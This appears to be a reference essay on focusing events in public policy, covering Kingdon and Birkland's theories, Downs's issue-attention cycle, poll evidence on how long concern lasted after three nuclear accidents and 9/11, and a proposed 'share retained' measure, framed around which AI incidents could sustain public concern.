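# Focusing events and which AI incidents could produce lasting public concern

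## What is a focusing event, and how can lasting concern be measured?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time and that draws their attention to a problem. The usual examples are earthquakes, oil spills, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks. Political scientists have studied such events since the 1980s, mostly to find out when they change what governments do. There has been less research on how long any resulting change in public concern lasts.

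An event's death toll is a poor guide to its effect on policy and public opinion. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 did harm too small to measure, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped technology policy, yet for decades afterwards no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody, but AI Impacts lists it, alongside mad cow disease, among the events behind a double-digit rise in opposition to genetically modified organisms in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but by the end of 2023 the suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory had produced only some efforts to ban risky virus research and no significant change in policy. The catalogue is rough, based partly on a quick reading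 of sources, and a change that followed an event was not necessarily caused by it. But the mismatch between deaths and consequences is far too large to be explained by the catalogue's roughness.

### From Kingdon's window to Birkland's definition

The term "focusing event" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon wanted to know why a government takes up one problem and not another. The agenda, meaning the set of problems that a government, the media or the public is paying attention to at a given time, is always short. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": problems, ready-made policy proposals, and politics (who holds office, the national mood, and pressure from interest groups). Occasionally someone joins them by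 attaching a proposal to a problem that people have just become alert to, while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a policy window. Either a disaster or a slow-moving indicator such as the unemployment rate can open one.

Kingdon thought a disaster usually needs an "accompaniment" to do this, such as a worry that people already half hold or a second event of the same kind. Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that all of Kingdon's transport interviewees who brought up air crashes did so in 1979, after two aircraft had collided over San Diego and, a few months later, a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago.

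The original category was also loose. It took in disasters, but also symbols that suddenly catch on (the CAT scanner as an emblem of runaway medical costs) and the private experiences of politicians. Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, kept only the disasters and gave them a definition tight enough to count with. It has five parts:

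1. The event is sudden.
2. It is relatively rare.
3. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls Birkland's 1997 study the gold standard among students of disaster policy. Birkland is one of the four authors, so that praise deserves somewhat less weight, but other researchers do use the study's definition widely.

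Air crashes make focusing events because they are rare and their harm is concentrated. Car crashes kill more people but mostly do not qualify, because the deaths come a few at a time, in different places. The third part of the definition includes events that hurt nobody but suggest that something could. The phrase "community of interest" means that the victims need not live near each other, so the users of one piece of software would qualify. Because everyone finds out at once, the industry or agency responsible cannot prepare its account in advance. Slow-building harms do not meet the definition, and DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 does not, since experts saw it coming over weeks.

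An event that meets all five conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event, because whether it focuses attention depends on what happens to the agenda afterwards. By one demanding test, most have no effect. *Upsetting the agenda* (Alexandrova, 2015) assembled 4,725 potential focusing events outside the European Union between 1975 and 2012: disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks with at least 100 casualties, and armed conflicts. It then searched for each event in the published conclusions of the European Council, the summit of EU leaders. Ninety-seven events, about 2%, appeared there. The rate was 0.5% for disasters and about 7% for violent acts. A larger death toll, a human cause and a location near the EU all raised the odds, but none guaranteed attention. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people,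 the leaders' next summit was about Greek debt.

The gap between violence and disaster is probably somewhat inflated, because Alexandrova's data count a whole year of a conflict as one event, which gives it more chances to come up. A summit that meets a few times a year is also harder to reach than a national parliament after a catastrophe in its own country. Still, 2% is a low base rate for large and terrible foreign events.

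Writers on AI risk use two related terms. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event that leads people to act against larger dangers. A stricter definition, quoted by AI Impacts, requires a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more concerned about the next catastrophe. A *fire alarm*, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term in a 2017 essay, is whatever creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable", whether or not it causes harm. A ringing fire bell is fairly weak evidence of a fire, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else heard it, so nobody feels foolish walking out. AI Impacts notes that people use both terms inconsistently, sometimes for any event that raises concern. Like "focusing event", "warning shot" includes the public's response in its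 definition, so predicting one means predicting how the public will behave as well as how a machine will fail.

### What does an event focus attention on?

Birkland's early work assumed a fairly orderly sequence in which something goes wrong, its causes become clear, officials study them, and policy improves. By 2019 Birkland had come to regard this account as too "mechanistic" and "at best incomplete", because it mistook greater attention to a problem for a clearer understanding of it.

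Birkland's plainest example is the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado. Within weeks Americans were blaming it on guns, video games, music, lax parents, communities that neglected their young people, and thin funding for prevention programmes. Congress eventually passed harsher penalties and more money for school security. It chose these measures because they were among the few it had both the constitutional power and the votes to enact, not because a debate about causes had favoured them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions that parts of the political right had wanted for years. It did not set up a commission to find out what had gone wrong until more than a year after the attacks. DeLeo and colleagues conclude more generally that a new law after a disaster is no evidence that anybody learned anything.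 Many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

An event sometimes breaks a deadlock on the problem it exposed. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, after fourteen years of stalemate over oil-spill legislation. Birkland emphasizes that people could see oiled birds and beaches in a place Americans thought of as pristine. Oil companies said little about that spill and preferred to talk about spills in general. Where the damage is invisible, as at Three Mile Island, an industry can present the event as proof that its safety systems worked.

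Even the basic claim that disasters open windows for policy change therefore holds only under some conditions. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events do change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, but that the effect varies considerably with the type of event and with who is already organised around the issue. In the 2019 account, a large event first produces many explanations and proposals, and the range then narrows as people notice which ideas are unlawful or hopeless. Supporters of change therefore have to act quickly, while opponents can mostly wait.

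### Why attention usually fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs explained why waiting tends to work. He thought that public attention to most domestic problems in America goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public is not interested. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public notices them. The second stage is alarmed discovery, often set off by a dramatic series of events, which Downs paired with "euphoric enthusiasm" about how quickly society could solve the problem. In the third stage, people begin to see what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that suit a great many of them, as smog comes from the cars they like. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some suppress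 the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually entering the alarmed discovery stage. The last is the post-problem stage, a "twilight realm" of lower attention with occasional revivals.

People who cite Downs often leave out his point that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those that have not. The agencies and programmes that a government creates during the surge almost always survive it. People also tend to leave out that Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. Those problems have three features to some degree: only a minority suffers from the problem (usually under 15% of the population), the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not stay exciting. A popular technology that badly harms a few of its users fits the first two fairly well.

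Downs had no data for any of this. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Peaks in reorganisation also came during or just after peaks of public concern, which suggests that the measure has some connection to opinion. But it measures changes in bureaucracy rather than public concern itself, and one would expect government to sustain a surge of attention better than the public does, because offices have budgets and staff who want to keep their jobs.

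The default expectation, then, is that public concern rises steeply, declines, and settles somewhat above its old level. Downs gave no timetable for this pattern. Anyone who thinks a particular event will keep public concern high for years needs a reason to expect an exception.

### Dread, signal value and amplification

One set of reasons concerns the risk itself. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings fell mostly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the sense that a risk is uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, while bicycles and power mowers scored low on both. Dread was the better predictor of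 how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings matched expected deaths more closely.

These dimensions help to explain why a small accident can matter more than a large one. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) uses the term *signal value* for the extent to which people see an event as a sign of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and do not conclude that they have become more dangerous. A minor mishap at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people infer that the operators do not understand or control the technology. The paper's other examples involve no accident. People may conclude that managers are hiding something when regulators or company officials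 resign on grounds of conscience, or that nobody understands the hazard when scientists quarrel in public over a study.

The rest of the paper is about how such inferences spread. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends each receive information about a risk, drop some of it, strengthen or weaken what is left, and pass it on. Four properties of the information tend to amplify the risk: volume, open dispute, dramatic presentation, and words or images that carry associations of their own ("dump", "mushroom cloud"). People then act on what they have heard, which affects sales, house prices, regulation and trust in similar technologies. Kasperson and colleagues compare these effects to ripples in a pond, and they can reach a company's competitors too. In one of their cases, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination.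 Rival French producers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

The reverse, called attenuation, also happens. In the 1980s, indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented dangers that drew little public interest.

This framework is persuasive as a description but weak as a theory, because it can fit any outcome. A strong public reaction can be explained as society amplifying the risk, and a weak one as society attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Claims about dread and unfamiliarity are easier to test because researchers can measure both before an accident. Signal value falls in between, because researchers can guess at it in advance from how well people think they understand a system, but can easily adjust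 the guess once the public has reacted.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

When someone says that an event "changed everything", they may mean any of four things.

News coverage is the easiest indicator to count. DeLeo and colleagues, for example, counted mentions of diseases in the *New York Times*. Coverage reflects what editors thought worth printing, and it can rise and fall sharply within days. There is a separate literature on large, sustained surges in coverage, known as media storms.

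Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. Salience is how readily they name an issue as important without a prompt, or weigh it when they vote. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question, such as Gallup's long-running one about the most important problem facing the country. Concern can be high while salience is low. A voter can truthfully say she is very worried about AI when asked about AI, and still answer "inflation" when asked to name the country's biggest problem.

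Salience and concern diverged on the environment, the issue Downs himself wrote about. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of polls by the American research institute Resources for the Future, found that pollution had largely vanished from people's answers about the biggest problem, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted and had not been "a mere flash in the pan". A researcher would have concluded that the environmental surge of around 1970 was over if they had used only the open question, and that it had lasted if they had used only the questions about support. If the institute read its polls correctly, Downs was right about salience but too pessimistic about concern.

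Policy change is the fourth outcome. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review, describes later revisions of Kingdon's theory that split the policy window in two, one for getting a problem onto the agenda and another for getting a measure adopted. Many issues get through the first window but not the second. Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led legislators' attention overall. When Schiff examined subjects separately, this held for AI's economic aspects but not its ethical ones.

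So a legislature can pass a law after an event that the public has already forgotten, or do nothing while the public stays worried for years.

### Share retained

To compare events as different as a reactor accident and a chatbot scandal, it helps to have one number for how much of a surge survives. *Share retained* is this reference's own yardstick, with no standing in the research literature:

share retained = (level after 12 months − level before) ÷ (peak level − level before)

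In a hypothetical example, 20% of people name a problem as the country's most important before an event, 50% do so at the peak, and 26% do so a year later. Of the 30-point rise, 6 points remain, so the share retained is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. A score of 0 means opinion returned to its starting level, and a score of 1 means it stayed at its peak. The formula works for either concern or salience, as long as the survey question stays the same and the two measures aren't mixed.

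The number is most misleading when opinion was already changing before the event. Suppose the 20% had been rising by 6 points a year. It would have reached 26% without the event, so the event had no lasting effect, but the formula still gives 0.2. If the figure had instead been falling by 6 points a year, it would have dropped to 14% without the event, so the event accounts for 12 points rather than 6. This matters for Three Mile Island because Birkland cites evidence that American nuclear policy had shifted well before 1979. Correcting for an earlier trend requires several polls from before the event, which often do not exist.

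Sparse polling can also miss the peak. If the first poll after the event was taken late, when the figure had already fallen from 50% to 35%, the same episode would score 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. Events that pollsters were slow to ask about will therefore seem to have had more lasting effects than they did.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the change was. An issue that rises from 2% to 4% and stays there scores a perfect 1, though the rise may be only sampling error, so the levels should appear alongside the ratio where they are available. Issues also compete for salience, so a recession in month ten will push almost every other issue down the list without making people less afraid of those issues. The twelve-month period is also a convention. Birkland's early studies looked for effects on the agenda over two years, and a trial, an official report or a second accident can raise the figure right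 at the twelve-month mark.

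## What did three nuclear accidents do to public opinion?

Nuclear power has the longest record of how accidents change opinion about a technology. Pollsters asked about it before Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so we can compare opinion before and after each accident. They mostly asked whether people supported nuclear power, which differs from concern, since a person can fear reactors and still want them when oil is expensive. The retained shares in this section therefore mostly measure how much of a fall in support lasted.

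Support dropped after all three accidents. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected four decades of polls and turned each into an acceptance score, the number of people in favour divided by the number who took a side. The median fall was 0.11 after Three Mile Island (11 countries), 0.33 after Chernobyl (17 countries) and 0.17 after Fukushima (32 countries). If 60 of every 100 people with a view had favoured nuclear power, a fall the size of Chernobyl's would have left 27. The three sets of countries differ, and the database keeps only the most favourable poll when a year had several, so the ranking of the three falls is more reliable than their exact sizes. The falls lasted much longer in some countries than in others.

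### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The radiation leak was small and killed nobody. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days earlier.

Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the nine months after the accident. In the first weeks, 41% of Americans said the accident had left them "deeply disturbed". Between half and three-quarters, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence. The most useful series comes from the pollster Harris, which asked whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear plants in the country. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident, 1 point just after it, and 12 points by January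 1980. After nine months, 14 of the 25 points lost had not been recovered, so the share of the drop retained was 0.56.

That number depends heavily on when opinion is measured. By August supporters' lead had recovered to 19 points, which would give a share of only 0.28. Then in late October a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and opponents were ahead in two polls that autumn. Anyone measuring in November would have concluded that the whole effect had lasted.

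A second series shows a similar result. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports the percentage of Americans who wanted to cut back the operation of nuclear plants until stricter regulations were in place. It was 40% in 1976, 66% after the accident and 55% in 1980, so the share of the increase retained was 0.58. But the 1976 reading was three years old by the time of the accident, and opinion had changed in the meantime.

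### Was American opinion already turning?

*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, gives some support to the common view that Three Mile Island turned Americans against nuclear power. In the longest series of US polls, a large majority favoured nuclear power before the accident, and the public was ambivalent after it.

Much of the shift against nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident, though. Supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in Harris's polls in the mid-1970s, but by only two to one in October 1978. In the October poll, Harris also found the first clear majority against having a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the local question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result. The accident also did little to change people's view of how safe the plants were. The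 percentage calling them "not so safe" rose by 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident, to 30%, so apparently most people who would come to fear reactors already did.

Reactor orders had also fallen before the accident. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a handful a year by the second half of the decade. According to Rosa, writing more than twenty years later, nobody had ordered one since 1978. The accident may have helped to keep orders at zero, but the long halt in construction that people often attribute to Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of the power of a harmless accident than it seems. The accident sped up a decline in support that had begun several years before, and roughly half of the extra fall remained at the end of the year. Correcting for the earlier trend would make the remaining effect smaller still.

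Birkland found that its effects on policy were also less concrete than those of a visible oil spill such as the *Exxon Valdez*. Resources for the Future describes the accident as "contradictory": neither side had to change its mind, because the industry's claim that its safety systems had worked satisfied people who already liked nuclear power, and those who disliked it could answer that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

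### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test and burned for days. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths start in the thousands and are still disputed.

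*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports surveys of the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Attitudes were more hostile after one month and had softened by six months, but at nineteen months they were more hostile than in any earlier survey. If the surveys had stopped at six months, the reaction would have appeared to be fading. Because the same people were surveyed each time, differences between samples can't explain the changes. The surveys still can't show that Chernobyl caused the second rise in hostility, because other events during those nineteen months could have contributed.

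Elsewhere in Europe, opposition usually jumped and then returned towards its long-term trend, according to earlier research that Bauer and colleagues summarise. The jump was larger where more fallout had landed. Sweden received a good deal of fallout, and Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, matched an annual national survey there with fallout levels in each respondent's municipality. Support for nuclear power fell further in the contaminated municipalities, but the gap began to close before the end of the 1980s. The Green party's extra votes there lasted longer and were still visible in most elections after 1988. This resembles Downs's point about agencies that outlive the public interest that created them.

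In the United States, which received very little fallout, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 61% in the mid-1970s to its lowest point, 19%, in May 1986, according to Langer Research (2011). In a national poll that Rosa cites, taken thirteen years after Chernobyl, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. The accident appears to have changed American opinion for more than a decade.

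It is less clear how much of the change was due to Chernobyl, and Rosa gave two different answers. In the article already cited, he wrote that Chernobyl "crystallized opposition by a vast majority of the public". But *IEEE Spectrum's Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports his view that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. In Gallup's polls, support for cutting back rose from 55% in 1980 to 66% after Chernobyl, which fits either account. The second seems somewhat more likely for the United States, because the accident happened far away in a type of reactor Americans did not use.

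### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the backup power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people, but radiation had killed no one by the time of the polls taken over the next two years.

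Japanese opinion changed more after Fukushima, and for longer, than American opinion ever had after a single accident. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls* (Kitada, 2013) compares thirty years of surveys. Before the accident, the share of people who wanted to abolish or reduce nuclear power had stayed between 20% and 30%. Four to six months after it, the share was 70%. Anxiety and distrust had grown, but people still thought nuclear power was useful, and 60% called it "inevitable".

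Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura, in *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, asked 500 adults living within 30 kilometres of Tokyo Station the same questions every winter. In January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident, 13.8% said that Japan should stop using nuclear power or consider stopping. A year later the figure was 48.8%, and in January 2013 it was 50.2%. They did not run the survey in the spring of 2011, so the peak is unknown. But more than half of the initial rise could have faded within ten months only if the peak was above 84%, which is hard to believe because the figure never got near that in later rounds. The survey also measured anxiety, which is closer to concern. About 50% felt anxious or somewhat anxious about nuclear power before the accident, 71% ten months after it, and 74% a year after that.

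In the United States, support for nuclear energy was back to its pre-Fukushima level within a year. A Gallup poll taken days after the accident, quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *New Gallup poll shows waning support in U.S. for nuclear power* (2011), found 44% in favour of building nuclear plants and 47% against. Seven in ten said they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster at home. Gallup's standard question asks whether people favour or oppose nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reports that 57% were in favour in early March 2011, just before the accident, and 57% in March 2012. The poll taken days after the accident used different wording, so the size of the initial dip is uncertain.

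| Accident, place and question | Before | Just after | Later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US: lead for building more plants (Resources for the Future) | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points at 9 months | 0.56 |
| Three Mile Island, US: cut back until rules are stricter (Gallup) | 40% (1976) | 66% | 55% (1980) | 0.58 |
| Fukushima, Tokyo area: stop or consider stopping (Shinoda and colleagues) | 13.8% | no reading | 48.8% at 10 months | above 0.5 |
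| Fukushima, US: favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% | no reading | 57% at 12 months | 0 |

Many of the dramatic worldwide figures from 2011 don't belong in a table like this, because they rely on people's memories of what they thought before the accident. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reported a fall from 54% to 38% across 24 countries. Ipsos appears to have worked out the 54% from interviews conducted after the accident. About a quarter of the 62% who were opposed said that Fukushima had changed their minds, or roughly the 16 points reported. A later Ipsos poll, described by NS Energy, put support back at 45%. Taken at face value, these figures make the share retained 0.56, but people remember their old opinions poorly. The Dutch researchers found only a weak relationship between how much people said their opinions had changed after Chernobyl and how much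 they really had. Bauer and colleagues compared recalled changes after Fukushima with successive polls and found that recall exaggerated them. If true support before the accident was below 54%, both the fall and the share of it that lasted were smaller.

Studies that surveyed the same people before and after the accident avoid this problem. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland from the autumn before the accident to the October after it, and found that the accident reduced their acceptance of nuclear power. So the fall abroad was real, even if the first headlines overstated it.

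### Why did Germany close its plants?

Ipsos asked people in 24 countries about nuclear power in the months after the Fukushima accident, and in all but India, the United States and Poland the prevailing view was that it was time for cleaner, safer sources. Public opposition was evidently far from enough to close a nuclear industry. DW's *Chain reaction* (2011) noted that six months after the accident, Germany was the only country that had decided to abandon nuclear power. Switzerland had chosen to run its reactors to the end of their lives and not replace them.

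German newspapers had been largely sceptical of nuclear power since 1972, by one count that Bauer and colleagues cite. After Chernobyl, Germany's acceptance score fell by 38 points, compared with 16 in Denmark. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out the reactors almost a decade before Fukushima. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives despite strong opposition, and a few months later the accident made that decision look reckless. In 2011 Merkel could therefore return to a policy that civil servants had already drafted and most of the opposition already supported, which is close to Kingdon's idea of a ready-made proposal that can be adopted when a policy window opens.

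Party competition made it politically risky for Merkel's government to wait. Germany had a well-established Green party for which nuclear power was a founding issue, and the state of Baden-Württemberg voted just over two weeks after the accident. After that election, the Greens led the government of a state that Merkel's Christian Democrats had run since 1953. Meyer and Schoen (2015) used several surveys and simulations to estimate how the policy change affected the coalition's vote. Voters had become more sceptical of nuclear power, most of all the governing parties' own supporters, who were also especially eager to believe that the government had really changed its mind. Meyer and Schoen conclude that the reversal could keep the coalition from losing votes but not gain it new ones. This was a modest motive, but probably a sufficient one in an election year. Germany shut its last three reactors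 in April 2023.

Among the eleven countries for which Bauer and colleagues had polls around both Chernobyl and Fukushima, Italy had the largest fall in acceptance of nuclear power each time. It had closed its reactors after Chernobyl, and in June 2011 its voters rejected a plan to build new ones. By the time of Fukushima, opponents of nuclear power in both Italy and Germany had already won the argument once.

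Britain's "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power survived the Fukushima accident, according to *PoliticsHome's Where was the Fukushima effect*. Wouter Poortinga, who ran surveys there before and after the accident, had expected it to disappear. He attributed its survival to British people blaming an earthquake and a tsunami, neither of which they expected at home. Finns similarly distinguished Japanese technology from their own. On this account, people's beliefs about the cause of the accident mattered as much as its effects. The official Japanese inquiry called it a man-made disaster, which would have been a much more worrying message for countries without earthquakes, but this doesn't seem to have changed many minds in Britain.

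### The recovery

Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors after the accident. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that in each *Asahi Shimbun* poll from 2013 until the early 2020s, only about 30% of people supported restarting them and 50% to 60% were opposed. Support rose to 38% in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fuel prices, and reached 51% in February 2023. An *Asahi* poll in February 2026 again found 51% in favour, with 35% opposed, according to NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). The restart of a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026 brought the number back in operation since the accident to 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

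Japanese opposition to reactor restarts held for about nine years and then gave way within two, but people have not become enthusiastic about nuclear power. *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (Nagata, 2026) describes a national survey for fiscal 2024 in which support for actively using nuclear power held steady and about a third of people, a record, answered "don't know".

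American support has recovered too, but its changes don't closely match the dates of the accidents. On Gallup's standard question, a majority has opposed nuclear energy only once since 1994, in 2016, which was five years after Fukushima and a time when fuel was cheap. By 2025 support was back at 61%, one point below the 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59% in favour of more plants, up from 43% five years earlier. In March 2026, 46% told Gallup (2026) that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019.

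*Nuclear Cognition* (2022) offers an explanation that suits both countries. It argues that the long swings in support follow how scarce people think energy is, and have little to do with how they see the risks of reactors. The timing in Japan after 2022 is good evidence for this. So is a finding from Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in polling on nuclear energy, that Americans who regard energy as a more serious problem are also more favourable to nuclear power. (Its headline figure of 77% in favour should be treated with care, since Gallup got 61% a year earlier with nearly the same question.)

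If this is right, the polls partly reflect the price of the alternatives. Fear of accidents can persist while support rises. In 2025, 44% of Americans who opposed more plants told Pew that safety was their main reason. In 2026, Gallup found 53% opposed to building a plant "in your area". Harris had found 56% against a local plant in 1978, before any of the three accidents.

### Deaths, unfamiliarity, secrecy and repetition

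The falls in acceptance follow the amount of radioactive material released, which was small at Three Mile Island, large at Fukushima and larger still at Chernobyl. After Chernobyl, opinion also changed more in the places with more fallout. The number of deaths known at the time can't account for the size of these reactions. Chernobyl's immediate toll was lower than that of many mining disasters, and the other two accidents had no known radiation deaths while most of the polling was going on. Three accidents are too few to prove a rule, but contamination that people couldn't see, and might already have eaten, seems to have disturbed them more than the number of deaths did.

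Slovic linked unfamiliarity to dread in ratings of hazards, but the evidence that it shaped reactions to nuclear accidents is more mixed. The strongest support comes from China, whose nuclear industry had only recently begun to expand when Fukushima happened. Huang found a significant fall in acceptance between surveys taken before and immediately after the accident. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that three years later the perceived risk had partly come down, but people objected to a plant in their own city more than they had before the accident. If unfamiliarity increases concern, countries that already ran reactors should have been calmer, and Bauer and colleagues found that they were. But Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, found across 42 countries that experience of running reactors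 was associated with favourable opinion before the accident and unfavourable opinion after it. Their data came from a poll that asked people to recall their earlier views, so Bauer and colleagues' result deserves more weight. Even so, familiarity offers little protection against concern if living near a reactor for thirty years also gives people a reason to imagine it failing.

Some form of official secrecy was present in all three accidents, so its effect on public opinion is hard to isolate. Consistent majorities of Americans accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, of concealing the danger, yet almost half of the lost support for nuclear power returned within nine months. The Soviet silence about Chernobyl was far worse and the public reaction far larger, but the accident also released far more radiation. In Japan, distrust grew along with anxiety after Fukushima,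 and the industry has continued to give people reasons for distrust. In 2026 the president and the chairperson of Chubu Electric Power said they would resign over years of manipulated earthquake data for two reactors (*Japan Today's Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*). Concealment plausibly makes a fall in support last longer, but none of these studies separates its effect from that of the accident itself.

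The evidence on repeated accidents is better. Bauer and colleagues found that the countries where acceptance of nuclear power fell most after Chernobyl were also those where it fell most after Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match). That figure is based on eleven countries, and Italy, which had by far the largest fall both times, must account for some of it. Responses to Three Mile Island barely predicted responses to either later accident. A second accident therefore seems to revive the reaction to an earlier one if that reaction was strong, and to have little effect if it was weak.

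The gap between accidents probably matters as well. Only seven years separated Three Mile Island from Chernobyl, and the share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear power rose from 55% to 66%, having never returned to its starting point of 40%. Fukushima came 25 years after Chernobyl. By then, acceptance of nuclear power had been rising in many countries since the mid-1990s, helped by the argument that reactors don't warm the climate, and much of the public was too young to remember the warnings against drinking milk after Chernobyl.

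## Do deliberate attacks hold attention longer than accidents?

The best-documented deliberate attack to compare with the three nuclear accidents is that of 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Americans still worry about terrorism more than they did just before that day, but within a few years most had stopped naming it as the country's main problem. Concern after several other deliberate attacks faded quickly on both measures, so intent alone doesn't seem to sustain concern.

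### Two ways of measuring the reaction to 9/11

Gallup has tracked the salience of terrorism by asking people to name the country's most important problem, and concern about terrorism by asking how worried they are that they or a relative will become a victim.

| When | Name terrorism as the top problem | Very or somewhat worried about becoming a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | under 0.5% (September 2001) | 24% (April 2000) |
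| Peak, October 2001 | 46% | 59% |
| One year after | 19% | 38% |
| Five years after | 11% | 45% |
| Nine or ten years after | 1% (August 2010) | 36% (August 2011) |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 16% | 51% |
| August 2026 | under 1% | 37% |

The salience figures up to 2010 come from Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010), and the latest from GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). The worry figures come from the full series Gallup released for the 25th anniversary of 9/11.

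One year after 9/11, salience and worry had each kept about 0.4 of their initial rise (19 of 46 points for salience and 14 of 35 for worry). Nine months after Three Mile Island, 0.56 of the shift in support for reactors remained. Support for reactors and fear of terrorists are too different for that gap to mean much, but by this measure the effect of 9/11 was not unusually durable. Salience and worry diverged only later, so a twelve-month measure misses the difference between them. Salience had lost almost all of its rise by 2010, while worry still kept about a third of its rise in 2011, as it does today.

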